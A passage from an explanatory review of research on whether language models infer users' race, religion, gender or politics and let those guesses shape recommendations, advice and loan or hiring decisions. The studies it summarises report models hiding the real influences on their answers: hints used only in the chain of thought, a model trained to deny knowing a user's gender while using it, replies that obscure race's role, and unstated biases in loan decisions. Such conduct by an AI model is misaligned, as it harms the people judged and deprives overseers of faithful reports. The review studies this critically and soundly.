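| Concept absent | 0.16 | 10% | 0.275 |
| Told to include it | 0.76 | 48% | 0.395 |
| Told not to mention it | 0.79 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Told not to mention a description of it | 0.66 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Told not to mention something unrelated | not given | 12% | 0.299 |

The probes could detect a forbidden concept about as well as one the model had been told to include. The pattern was similar in two other small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not find the full white bear effect, since a forbidden concept was somewhat less detectable than a requested one across most layers and methods, though it was far more detectable than an absent one.

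The evidence that forbidden concepts affected the output is much weaker. In matched prompts, forbidding a concept raised the output's similarity to it by 0.012 compared with leaving it out of the prompt, while including the concept raised similarity by 0.120. Some of the smaller increase may also be sensible behavior. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead, as a careful person might.

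The small effect also reverses against a fairer control, a prompt that forbids something unrelated. Outputs were closer to the concept under this control than when the prompt forbade the concept itself, by about the same 0.012. Prohibitions of any kind may therefore shift the output, and forbidding a particular concept may slightly reduce its influence. However, Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the concept when it was forbidden but kept them in the other conditions. This probably raised the similarity scores of both controls, and it may partly explain why the table shows rates of exactly 0%.

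Ramnauth and Scassellati also examined attention heads, the components that move information from one position to another. Overall, the model attended slightly less to the words for a concept when told to avoid it than when told to include it. A few heads in the middle layers attended more, which might mean that they help the model monitor what it must leave out. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational because they did not edit the activations to see whether the output changed. They showed that the model encodes forbidden concepts, but not that it uses them.

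There are further reasons for caution in applying the result to sensitive attributes:

- The models were given an instruction, while refusal training changes the weights.
- The prompt itself named or described the concept, so it would be surprising if no trace of it remained. The job seeker's prompt never mentions religion.
- When the probes used only the last position in the prompt, the effect of forbidding the concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded. The model predicts its next token from that position, so the fading matters, although the model can still draw on earlier positions as it writes.
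- All three models were small by the standards of 2026.

A result from Anthropic partly addresses the worry about size. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activations contained more of the word's direction when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. But even when it was told not to, they contained more than in a baseline where the word was absent. Lindsey found this in all the Claude models he tested, from small ones to the most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1. Like Ramnauth and Scassellati's prompts, his instructions named the word.

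### When a decision passes through text

Blocking a statement could work if the model needed the statement to make its decision. A company could set this up by having one model summarize an application and a second model decide from the summary alone. If a filter removed every mention of religion from the summary, the second model would not see those mentions. The summary could still contain proxies for religion, so the company would only have achieved fairness through unawareness, but that is better than showing the second model the attribute itself.

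A single model that writes a chain of thought before answering looks similar. It might write "the user is probably Muslim", then choose jobs partly because of that sentence. But it can also draw on the original remark while it chooses, so removing the sentence may not stop the remark from influencing the choice.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often models' answers omit influences that their chains of thought mention. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with six kinds of misleading hint. In one, a professor favored a wrong answer, and in another, the prompt claimed that someone had obtained the answer key without authorization. The models chose the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 of about 35,000 responses. Young then searched the chain of thought and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

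| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint only in their chain of thought. Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7% of cases, and Qwen3.5-27B in 19.6%. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out the right answer, noted that the answer key gave C, then decided to go with C and gave the user only that letter.

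That example also shows a weakness in the headline figure. In the models that omitted hints most often, many of the answers were a single letter, so they couldn't mention anything. A user still wouldn't know why the model chose that letter, but the model hadn't written an explanation that left out the hint. Some answers were worse. When asked about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its chain of thought that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported the correct option, but its answer defended the hinted option with a new argument about dilute urine.

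Other limitations affect the exact percentages. A search for words such as "source" or "pattern" will miss paraphrases and catch some irrelevant uses. About 6.5% of the responses reached a length limit, so their answers may have been cut short. Young also counted every answer that matched the hinted wrong option as following the hint, though models would have made some of those mistakes without the hint. These problems are unlikely to explain the difference between 55.4% and 0.5%.

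In most of these cases, a filter on the answer would find no mention of the hint to block. Filtering the chain of thought as well would still miss the 11.8% in which neither text mentioned the hint. Researchers have found the same omission in simulated hiring, where models made biased decisions without mentioning race or gender in their chains of thought.

Disclosure did not stop hints from influencing answers either. DeepSeek-R1 was among the models that disclosed hints most often, but it chose the professor's wrong answer on 328 of 498 questions. If a model can follow a hint while openly reporting it, there is no particular reason to expect that teaching the model not to report the hint will stop it from following the hint.

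### From not saying to not using

A model can learn to deny a belief and act on it at the same time. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to do this. They trained it further on 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle. The answers always suited a user of one gender, though neither the questions nor the answers stated that gender. Other training examples taught the model to deny any knowledge of the user's gender.

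When Cywiński and colleagues tested their model on new questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender, it did about as well as the original model did when told the gender. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. So one model can use a belief in its answers and also deny having it. We can't infer from this how often ordinary refusal training produces that combination, because the researchers trained for both behaviors on purpose. Their model had also learned one fixed gender during training, whereas an assistant would have to infer it from each user's messages.

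Evidence from commercial models suggests that training on statements sometimes generalizes only to similar-looking tasks. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares stereotyping across several kinds of task, on a scale where 0.5 is roughly neutral and higher scores mean more stereotyped responses. On question answering, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156, leaning strongly against stereotypes. On sentence completion, which looks less like a test of bias, safety-trained models refused only 9.7% of the time and scored 0.815. If the models had fully generalized a norm against discrimination, they would have scored similarly on both tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's score was also well below neutral, which suggests that the models had learned to avoid stereotyped answers in a recognizable format.

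*Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested prompting strategies on Llama 3 8B, including asking the model to reflect on its own answer. None consistently stopped the model's existing biases from carrying over to a new task.

The most direct test of whether better statements lead to fairer decisions had more hopeful results. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Before training, Llama-3.1 8B gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 78% and the other answer 22%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The training penalizes the squared difference between the two probabilities, and a second penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior on neutral text. This reduced the gap to 6 points.

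Arzaghi and colleagues then adapted the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from short descriptions of people, and compared them with models that had not had the extra training. The models with the extra training were fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons, which covered three measures of fairness for each combination of model and task. Accuracy did not change significantly.

The gains were mostly small. In Gemma-2 2B, for example, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 31.3 to 30.3 percentage points. There were also failures, such as on the credit task, where the gap between men and women in Llama's predictions more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 points. That dataset is small, so its results are erratic.

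This is evidence that changing what a model says about groups can change its decisions about individuals. In the screening example, this corresponds to reducing the weight the model gives to group membership. But Arzaghi and colleagues trained their models to give balanced answers, whereas a model trained to decline to say who struggles with loans gets no training signal about whether women and men should be equally likely answers. The descriptions in their income task also stated each person's sex, so the result may not extend to attributes a model has to infer.

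The same experiments suggest that the type of training matters a lot. Arzaghi and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Developers often use this kind of method to teach refusals. Here, the better answer was the one that went against the stereotype. The gap in Llama fell only from 0.56 to 0.51, and the other two models changed about as little. Arzaghi and colleagues did not test the effect on later decisions, but the answers themselves changed so little that there was little change to carry over to those decisions.

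### Does training remove the representation?

Training could also work by erasing what statements and decisions have in common, though early evidence suggested that it rarely does. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, in artificial settings where a model's abilities could be tracked. Fine-tuning usually left the abilities in place and added a small change on top, which the paper called a wrapper. An ability that seemed lost came back after a few more training steps on a task that needed it.

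Researchers still describe safety training this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports the view that it often acts as a wrapper that suppresses behavior without removing what underlies it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) gives a possible reason, which is that training after pretraining uses relatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly. But a modest change can be enough to alter behavior. In the screening example, changing a single weight from 0.5 to zero would close the gap completely and leave every estimate of group membership intact.

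Something like this may have happened to political content in Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the model before and after alignment training. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the aligned model that separated Republican from Democratic text. She then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The original model completed them as an advocate would, sometimes for the left and sometimes for the right. The aligned model set out arguments on both sides, and its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the original model's range. That narrowing is hard to interpret because the direction may not mean the same thing in the original model.

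Her steering experiments are more informative. She pushed the activations of both versions toward particular kinds of partisan rhetoric. When pushed toward attacks on President Biden, the original model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the aligned model described what the programs are for. Tam concludes that alignment training kept the partisan representation but cut the connection between it and the text.

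This result counts against a simple version of the argument. Training stopped the model from announcing a political position, and it also stopped a partisan representation from shaping a whole paragraph. So an attribute can remain readable in a model's activations but have little effect on what it writes. The disconnection was incomplete, though, because in earlier work Tam changed the aligned model's political stance by steering it along the full partisan direction. She suggests that a model's representation of its user's politics might have a similar effect over a long conversation, but she did not test this.

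Training can also strengthen a representation's influence on a model's answers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines why models defer to irrelevant cues, such as an answer the user has suggested. Most of the pretrained models it covers almost never did so. Alignment training made the internal direction for following such cues three to five times stronger, and the direction then affected the models' answers. The increase in strength was measured in one family of models, and one pretrained model already followed the cues. There is also evidence that alignment training changes how models represent race. Evidence that training has changed a representation therefore doesn't show that the representation has less influence on decisions, because the change could increase, reduce or redirect that influence.

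Tam's experiments also didn't test outputs where the model has to choose between options, which matter most for the job seeker. Her prompts allowed the model to present both sides, and it did. Other researchers have found that language models lean left on questionnaires that require them to agree or disagree, and Tam thinks the format may explain the difference. Choosing ten jobs or ranking two applicants is more like answering those questionnaires, since the model can't avoid favoring some options over others.

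## Do attributes that nobody states change a model's recommendations?

A model can act on a user's unstated race, age or religion only if the user's text gives some sign of it, as ordinary writing often does. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including sex, age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a commuter was in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving maneuver used mainly there. Anonymization software left slang and context from which the models could still infer details such as age and location.

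The 85% figure covers only attributes that a person could also work out. Staab and colleagues produced the correct answers by reading the comments themselves, and they labelled only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible user-attribute pairs. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They had Kimi K2.6, a powerful open-weight model, guess people's attributes from 7,481 real chatbot conversations, and compared its guesses with what the people had reported about themselves. Kimi did better than always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on two smaller models did only somewhat better than guessing. With two equally common groups, the best probes scored about 70, compared with about 50 for guessing.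 A single conversation may therefore reveal much less about someone than a long history of comments can.

Some models also guess a user's attributes when they have no evidence. When Panda and colleagues asked models to guess who had written neutral questions, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named an attribute almost every time, whereas GPT-5 almost always abstained. The guesses mostly defaulted to a well-off, highly educated white man in a city.

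These defaults might also affect ordinary answers. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed that a man had asked a question, its normal answer was slightly closer in meaning to one written for a man than to one written for a woman, with average distances of 0.93 and 0.96. The pattern reversed when it guessed a woman. But the question's topic could explain both results. A question about caring for a relative might make the model guess "female" and also write the kind of answer it would give a woman, without the guess affecting the answer.

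### Guesses that direct questions miss

Implicit personalization occurs when a model changes its answers based on cues about who the user is, rather than anything the user has said outright. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied how it develops over a conversation by simulating 14,000 conversations with three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated users introduced themselves, sometimes stating a demographic group, and then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some conversations mentioned neutral items, such as bread, while others mentioned items stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup for Asian people.

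When users had not stated their group, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?" But linear probes detected large changes. After conversations with Asian stereotypes, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Indirect requests also revealed some guesses. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

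This is good evidence that a model can decline to name a group while encoding a guess about it, but weaker evidence that the guess forms spontaneously. To measure the guess, the researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute), which can lead the model to work out an answer. The request for a story also meant that Llama had to choose a culture or stay vague.

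Some guesses persisted after the user had stated a different identity. When white users discussed interests stereotypically linked to another race, Gemma's probe favored the stereotyped group over the stated one. It also favored the stereotyped gender when non-binary users mentioned stereotypically male or female interests. Llama's probe assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. When the stated and stereotyped genders conflicted, Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

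The researchers could largely correct this by steering the activations toward the identity the user had stated. This worked much less well for users who had not stated an identity. Steering toward "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. Replacing one belief about a user with another may be easier than making a model act as if it had none.

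### Unstated cues and film recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether indirect cues to a user's demographic group change a model's recommendations, and whether an internal signal accounts for the change. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. In one version, each user message contained a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. The other version had neutral filler instead. Neither version stated the user's demographic group, and both ended with a request for five film recommendations.

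The cues covered nine groups: Black, Asian and white people; men and women; and children, adolescents, adults and older adults. Each group had 50 pairs of conversations. Yan and colleagues ran them on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They measured the change by comparing the meaning of the films' plot summaries, and by the share of the five films that GPT-4o classed as associated with the cued group. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's labels for 93% of films on race, 83% on gender and 63% on age.

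Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues for white users changed none. Cues for adults had a significant effect only on Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Seven of the nine cues had an effect on Llama, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, six on Mistral and four on Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues counted an effect if either measure was significant at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. Even if no cue had any effect, this method would produce about one false positive per model, so chance probably does not explain most of the results.

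Cues that a user is white had no effect, which fits the defaults that Panda and colleagues found. If a model already treats an unknown user as white, such a cue is unlikely to change its list.

To find an internal signal, Yan and colleagues recorded the activation at the last position of the request, just before the model began to answer. They calculated

‖*A*(cued) − *A*(neutral)‖ / ‖*A*(request alone)‖

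where *A* is the activation and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The ratio is larger when the cues change the activation more. They averaged it over ten layers, which they chose by copying activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one and checking where this did most to reproduce the cued output.

The signal was generally larger in the conversations where the recommendations changed more. Its correlation with the change in plot summaries ranged across the models from 0.49 to 0.82 for Black cues and from 0.39 to 0.71 for child cues. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues on Llama, where the signal accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how much the recommended films changed. For white cues, no correlation exceeded 0.34. The pattern on Llama was broadly similar for books and articles, though not for every cue. The correlation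 between the signal and the share of female-associated items was 0.66 for films but close to zero for articles.

Real users reveal several things about themselves at once, so the researchers also combined cues to two attributes. The change in plot summaries was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. A list of five films has limited room for both influences. But part of the shortfall may come from the measure, because any edit to a conversation can swap a film or two, and adding the two separate changes counts that effect twice. When the researchers instead counted films associated with each attribute, the two effects added up almost exactly.

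### Removing the signal compared with asking the model to ignore it

A correlation doesn't show that a model uses the signal, so Yan and colleagues averaged the activation differences to get a direction for each attribute, and removed that direction while three of the models generated their lists. They compared this with prompting the models to ignore the attribute. The conversations contained cues to two attributes, so they could also check whether removing one affected the other.

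The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of films associated with the targeted attribute. A negative number means the method reduced the attribute's apparent influence.

| Model | Target (other cue present) | Removing the direction | Instruction to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gender (race) | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race (age) | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race (gender) | −9.2 | −4.4 |
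| Llama-3-8B | Race (gender) | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender (race) | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Age (race) | +1.8 | −7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender (age) | +0.6 | −6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Age (gender) | +0.2 | −5.4 |

Removal reduced the share significantly in 7 of 18 settings. The largest reduction, on Mistral, was a little under one film per list of five. The instruction sometimes backfired, but it worked clearly better than removal for gender and age on Llama. By the plot-summary measure, removal matched or beat the instruction in 16 of the 18 settings. That measure overstates how well removal works, because almost any disruption to the model moves its list away from the original.

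The comparison in the table also favors removal, because the researchers report the strength that worked best in each setting. In the four rows where removal reduced the share, they removed two to five times the exact amount, which pushes the activations past zero. In the other four rows, they removed only half the exact amount. At the highest strength, only 39% to 59% of the original films remained on the lists. A cleaner test is to delete the direction exactly. In one run, this reduced the share of race-associated films on Qwen3-8B by 6.0 points when age cues were also present, while an equally large change in a random direction increased it by 0.9 points. This is evidence that Qwen3-8B both encodes the signal and uses it.

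Removing one attribute sometimes also affected recommendations associated with another. On Mistral, removing gender left race-associated films almost unchanged. But on Qwen3-8B, removing race reduced race-associated films by 13.0 points and age-associated films by 10.4 points.

### When is the change useful tailoring?

Many people want recommendations that suit them. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may be glad to see more films by Black directors, and a child should get films suitable for children. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that removing the age signal could make it harder to protect children from unsuitable films. Some developers are likely to treat this kind of inference as a skill. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a test of assistants' long-term memory, gives credit for recommendations that draw on implicit cues about the user. It also includes questions where the correct response is to say that the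 evidence is insufficient.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, propose looking at what the user has asked for. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" wants the model to consider race when it suggests universities. A student who mentions volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities has not asked for this. A model that was only following users' wishes would tailor its suggestions by race for the first student but not the second.

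Researchers tested seven popular models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, with about 120,000 requests for universities or neighborhoods. Explicit statements of race had the largest effect. Users who said they were Black, for example, received neighborhoods with a higher share of Black residents. References to organizations or activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect in the same direction. Dialect alone had little or no effect on which places the models recommended, but it affected how the models described those places. When users had similar test scores and the same concerns about cost, the models put more emphasis on lenient admissions for Hispanic-associated dialect and on part-time work for Black-associated dialect. This is hard to defend as tailoring, because the users' stated needs don't explain the difference.

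Users can't easily detect this. When Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations, the replies tended to obscure its role. The recommendations weren't neutral even when users gave no sign of their race. White users received similar suggestions whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get suggestions that matched it.

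The tailoring objection is much weaker when the right answer cannot depend on the attribute. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, by Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), introduced a set of advice questions that several later studies reuse. In some, the user asks whether to see a doctor about symptoms for which race and gender make no difference. In others, the user gives their job, location, education and experience and asks what salary to request. If the recommended salary changes with the user's race, the model isn't tailoring its advice to a preference.

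### Is the model responding to identity or to the cue itself?

Even an unjustified change in recommendations need not involve a belief about the user's identity. A model might associate playground games directly with animated films, without representing the user as a child. Yan and colleagues say that their main experiment cannot rule this out, because the cued conversations also differ in subject matter. Talking about playgrounds would by itself change the model's activations and the films it recommends.

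Researchers can separate the explanations by signaling the same attribute in several ways. If the user's identity causes the change, a typical Black name, a Black-associated dialect and the statement "User is a Black male" should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on health, salaries and the law.

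The type of cue affected the models' answers more than the race it signaled. When the same type of cue was used for Black and white users, answers shifted from the no-cue baseline in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.98. When different types of cue signaled the same race, the correlation was only about 0.66. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users received better outcomes with at least one cue and white users with at least one other. Some of the similarity within each type may be trivial, since adding any note about a user might change a model's answers. But the reversals are strong evidence against a single, stable effect of race.

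*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of cue on seven models. Different cues had more similar effects in these experiments, but the choice of cue could still change the conclusion about bias, and explicit cues had stronger effects than subtle ones. An audit that tests only explicit statements of users' race may therefore overestimate the effect of race in ordinary conversations.

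Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race and compared the guesses with the advice. GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users as Black when the prompt said they were, but at most 36% from names, about 10% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. When it inferred that a user was Black, it recommended a salary about $1,240 higher than when it inferred that the user was white. The race that the cue was meant to signal had no significant effect after controlling for the guess. This supports the view that a model's belief about a user's identity sometimes affects its advice, and shows that the effect need not disadvantage the minority group.

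OLMo 2 may be an example of the opposite. It never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that language can affect a model's answers even when no inference about race can be measured. However, a model's guess when asked is an imperfect measure of what it represents. Even when the prompt said users were Black, OLMo 2 failed to identify about a third of them as Black.

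Another design compares users who share a group with users who share a topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues attached the advice questions to tens of thousands of real conversations and ran them on three models, the largest being Qwen3.6 27B. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
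| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group added at most $25. Users who had discussed luxury travel tended to get higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed job hunting tended to get lower ones. In each of the three models, the average recommendations for any two groups differed by at most $883. On the yes-or-no questions, the models gave different answers to at most two of 50. These small differences are the best evidence against the idea that models routinely guess who users are from a conversation and treat them very differently as a result.

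Topics can still act as proxies for demographic features. Younger people discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries for them. When the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic features typically fell by about 15%, so topic apparently explains some of that influence but not most of it. Telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. A model responding to a topic may not treat that instruction as relevant.

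A more direct test is to learn a direction from conversations that state the user's identity, then remove it from conversations that contain only cues. If the cues then have less effect, they probably influence recommendations partly through a representation of identity. Yan and colleagues ran this test as a check on their main method. Removing the direction moved film recommendations away from the cued pattern in all nine combinations of model and attributes they report, though usually by less than removing the direction learned from cues. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced age-associated films by 15.5 points, while removing the direction learned from cues did not reduce them. These results are suggestive, but the researchers subtracted up to five times the amount needed to remove the direction exactly, and a direction learned from "I am a child" may include associations with playgrounds and cartoons.

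### Assistants with memory

Memory gives an assistant more evidence about a user and lets an inference from one remark affect much later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts using GPT-4o and gave them opinions typical of US Republican or Democratic voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs. They stored the opinions either in memory or as custom instructions, then started new chats on other subjects.

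When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT told the user with Republican opinions in their custom instructions to support traditional values and secure borders. It told the user with Democratic opinions to invest in education and act on climate change. Its answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change hardly differed between the two. The study is small, with eight questions and mostly one answer to each, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences in wording. The users had also stated their political opinions outright, so some tailoring is unsurprising, although an opinion about guns is a poor reason to give someone a different list of the world's problems.

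*PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a memory failure when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer but a stored belief or an inferred attribute inappropriately shifts the answer toward the user's views.

The influence can also extend to what a model leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that stored preferences made assistants omit critical information, whether the user had stated the preference, the model had inferred it or a web page had planted it. In most of these cases, the assistant gave the user no sign that anything was missing. When a choice depended on the user's values, two models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80% to 95% of answers after a preference was planted, but never did so when their memory was neutral. These experiments tested preferences rather than attributes such as race or religion, but a preference can be a proxy for one. An assistant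 that never saves a user's religion might still save that they prefer halal restaurants.

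## Do they change rankings and decisions about people?

When an employer asks a model to judge a CV, the applicant isn't part of the conversation, so they can't correct a wrong guess about themselves and may never learn why the employer turned them down. A wish for tailored answers doesn't justify using these guesses in such decisions either, since few people want a lender to consider their religion.

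### Models that pass direct tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first report that GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. When a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. It wrote about different social groups in a similar tone and treated them almost identically in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

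They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models from 2023 and early 2024 two less direct tests, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. All eight had been trained using human feedback.

The word association test adapts a psychology experiment in which people sort words into categories at speed. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each. Its score is

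(share of group A's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit it) − 1

which runs from −1 to 1, with zero as neutral. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girls' seven subjects were arts or humanities and five of the boys' seven were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which scores 1.

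In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each person one of two roles. For example, when a married couple called Julia and Ben were to lead workshops on weddings and management, GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop.

Each test showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Word association scores averaged about 0.4 standard deviations above neutral. The decisions were less biased. The reported test statistic implies that about 61% of them disadvantaged the marginalized group, compared with 50% for a neutral model.

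Bai and colleagues put an association test and a decision test in a single prompt for GPT-4 to find out how well associations predict decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.4). If a model with a neutral score discriminates 50% of the time, a model with the maximum score would do so 73% of the time.

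That is a moderately strong link, but the study's design made one easier to find. The researchers wrote the decisions to match the associations, and GPT-4 had its own sorted word list in its context when it chose. The result shows that a stereotype can carry over into a closely related choice, but it is weaker evidence about hiring, where a model has a whole CV to consider.

The form of the question also mattered. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. For instance, it nearly always agreed that a female student should study science.

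### Influences missing from the chain of thought

Tests like these can only find biases that somebody has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They look for unverbalized biases, meaning attributes that shift a model's decisions without appearing as a reason in its chain of thought. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Their method has five steps:

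1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision. It doesn't receive the tested model's answers.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in the attribute. A checking model looks for other differences, which led the researchers to discard 42% of the suggested attributes.
3. The tested model reasons about each version and accepts or rejects it.
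4. A further model reads the reasoning for every pair in which the decision flipped. The researchers drop the attribute if the reasoning cites it as a factor in more than 30% of these pairs.
5. A statistical test compares the number of flips in each direction. If the attribute had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. The standard of proof rises with the number of attributes tested.

The researchers applied this to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

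The search found 52 unverbalized biases, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, averaging 3.4. Many of them overlap, because changing a first name and changing the pronouns count as separate tests of gender. Effects of gender and of race or ethnicity appeared in all three tasks. Some models also favored formal writing, good English or, in one case, fluent Spanish for a job that didn't require it. The hiring effects were smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found on the same résumés.

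In one example, two loan applications differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, treating the applicant's debts relative to income as insurmountable. It approved the other, judging that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

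A single flip is weak evidence that religion affected the decision, because the models could give different answers to identical applications. The reported significance level implies that the decision flipped in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. Chance probably explains many of these flips, and we wouldn't expect a model to cite religion where it made no difference, so the 12.4% figure is less striking than it looks. But that figure means the models cited religion in only about 43 pairs. Even if religion affected the decision in all 43, they would account for less than half of the 93 extra approvals.

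The largest loan effect was also in Claude Sonnet 4, which approved minority applicants 6.0 points more often when the application stated their ethnicity. One application came from a janitor with an income of $156,564. The model called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when the application listed him as Caucasian, but called it a strong income when the application listed him as African American. Ethnicity was a stated factor in only 1.7% of the flipped decisions.

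The 30% threshold allows for mistakes by the model that checks the reasoning. That model agreed with human readers on 84% of samples, and when it disagreed, it usually found a mention that they had not. Arcuschin and colleagues report that the exact threshold matters little, because models tended to cite a given attribute either often or hardly at all.

This step excluded many attributes. Religion counts as an unverbalized bias in loans only for Claude Sonnet 4, because the other six models mentioned it too often. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned attributes most often. In one race-related test, it brought up the attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Its mentions counted whether it gave an applicant's background as a point in their favor, as it sometimes did in admissions, or called the background irrelevant, as it tended to do in loans.

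An excluded attribute may still affect decisions, as when a model openly gives credit for ethnicity, so the 52 effects are not a full count of the biases in these models. But the procedure drops many attributes because they are mentioned often, before it compares any decisions, so exclusion isn't evidence that an attribute had an effect.

To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or penalize certain attributes. They detected 85% of the biases it was told to hide and correctly excluded all those it was told to state. This supports their main result that someone who reads only the reasoning would miss some of the attributes that affect a model's decisions.

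### Which groups do models favor?

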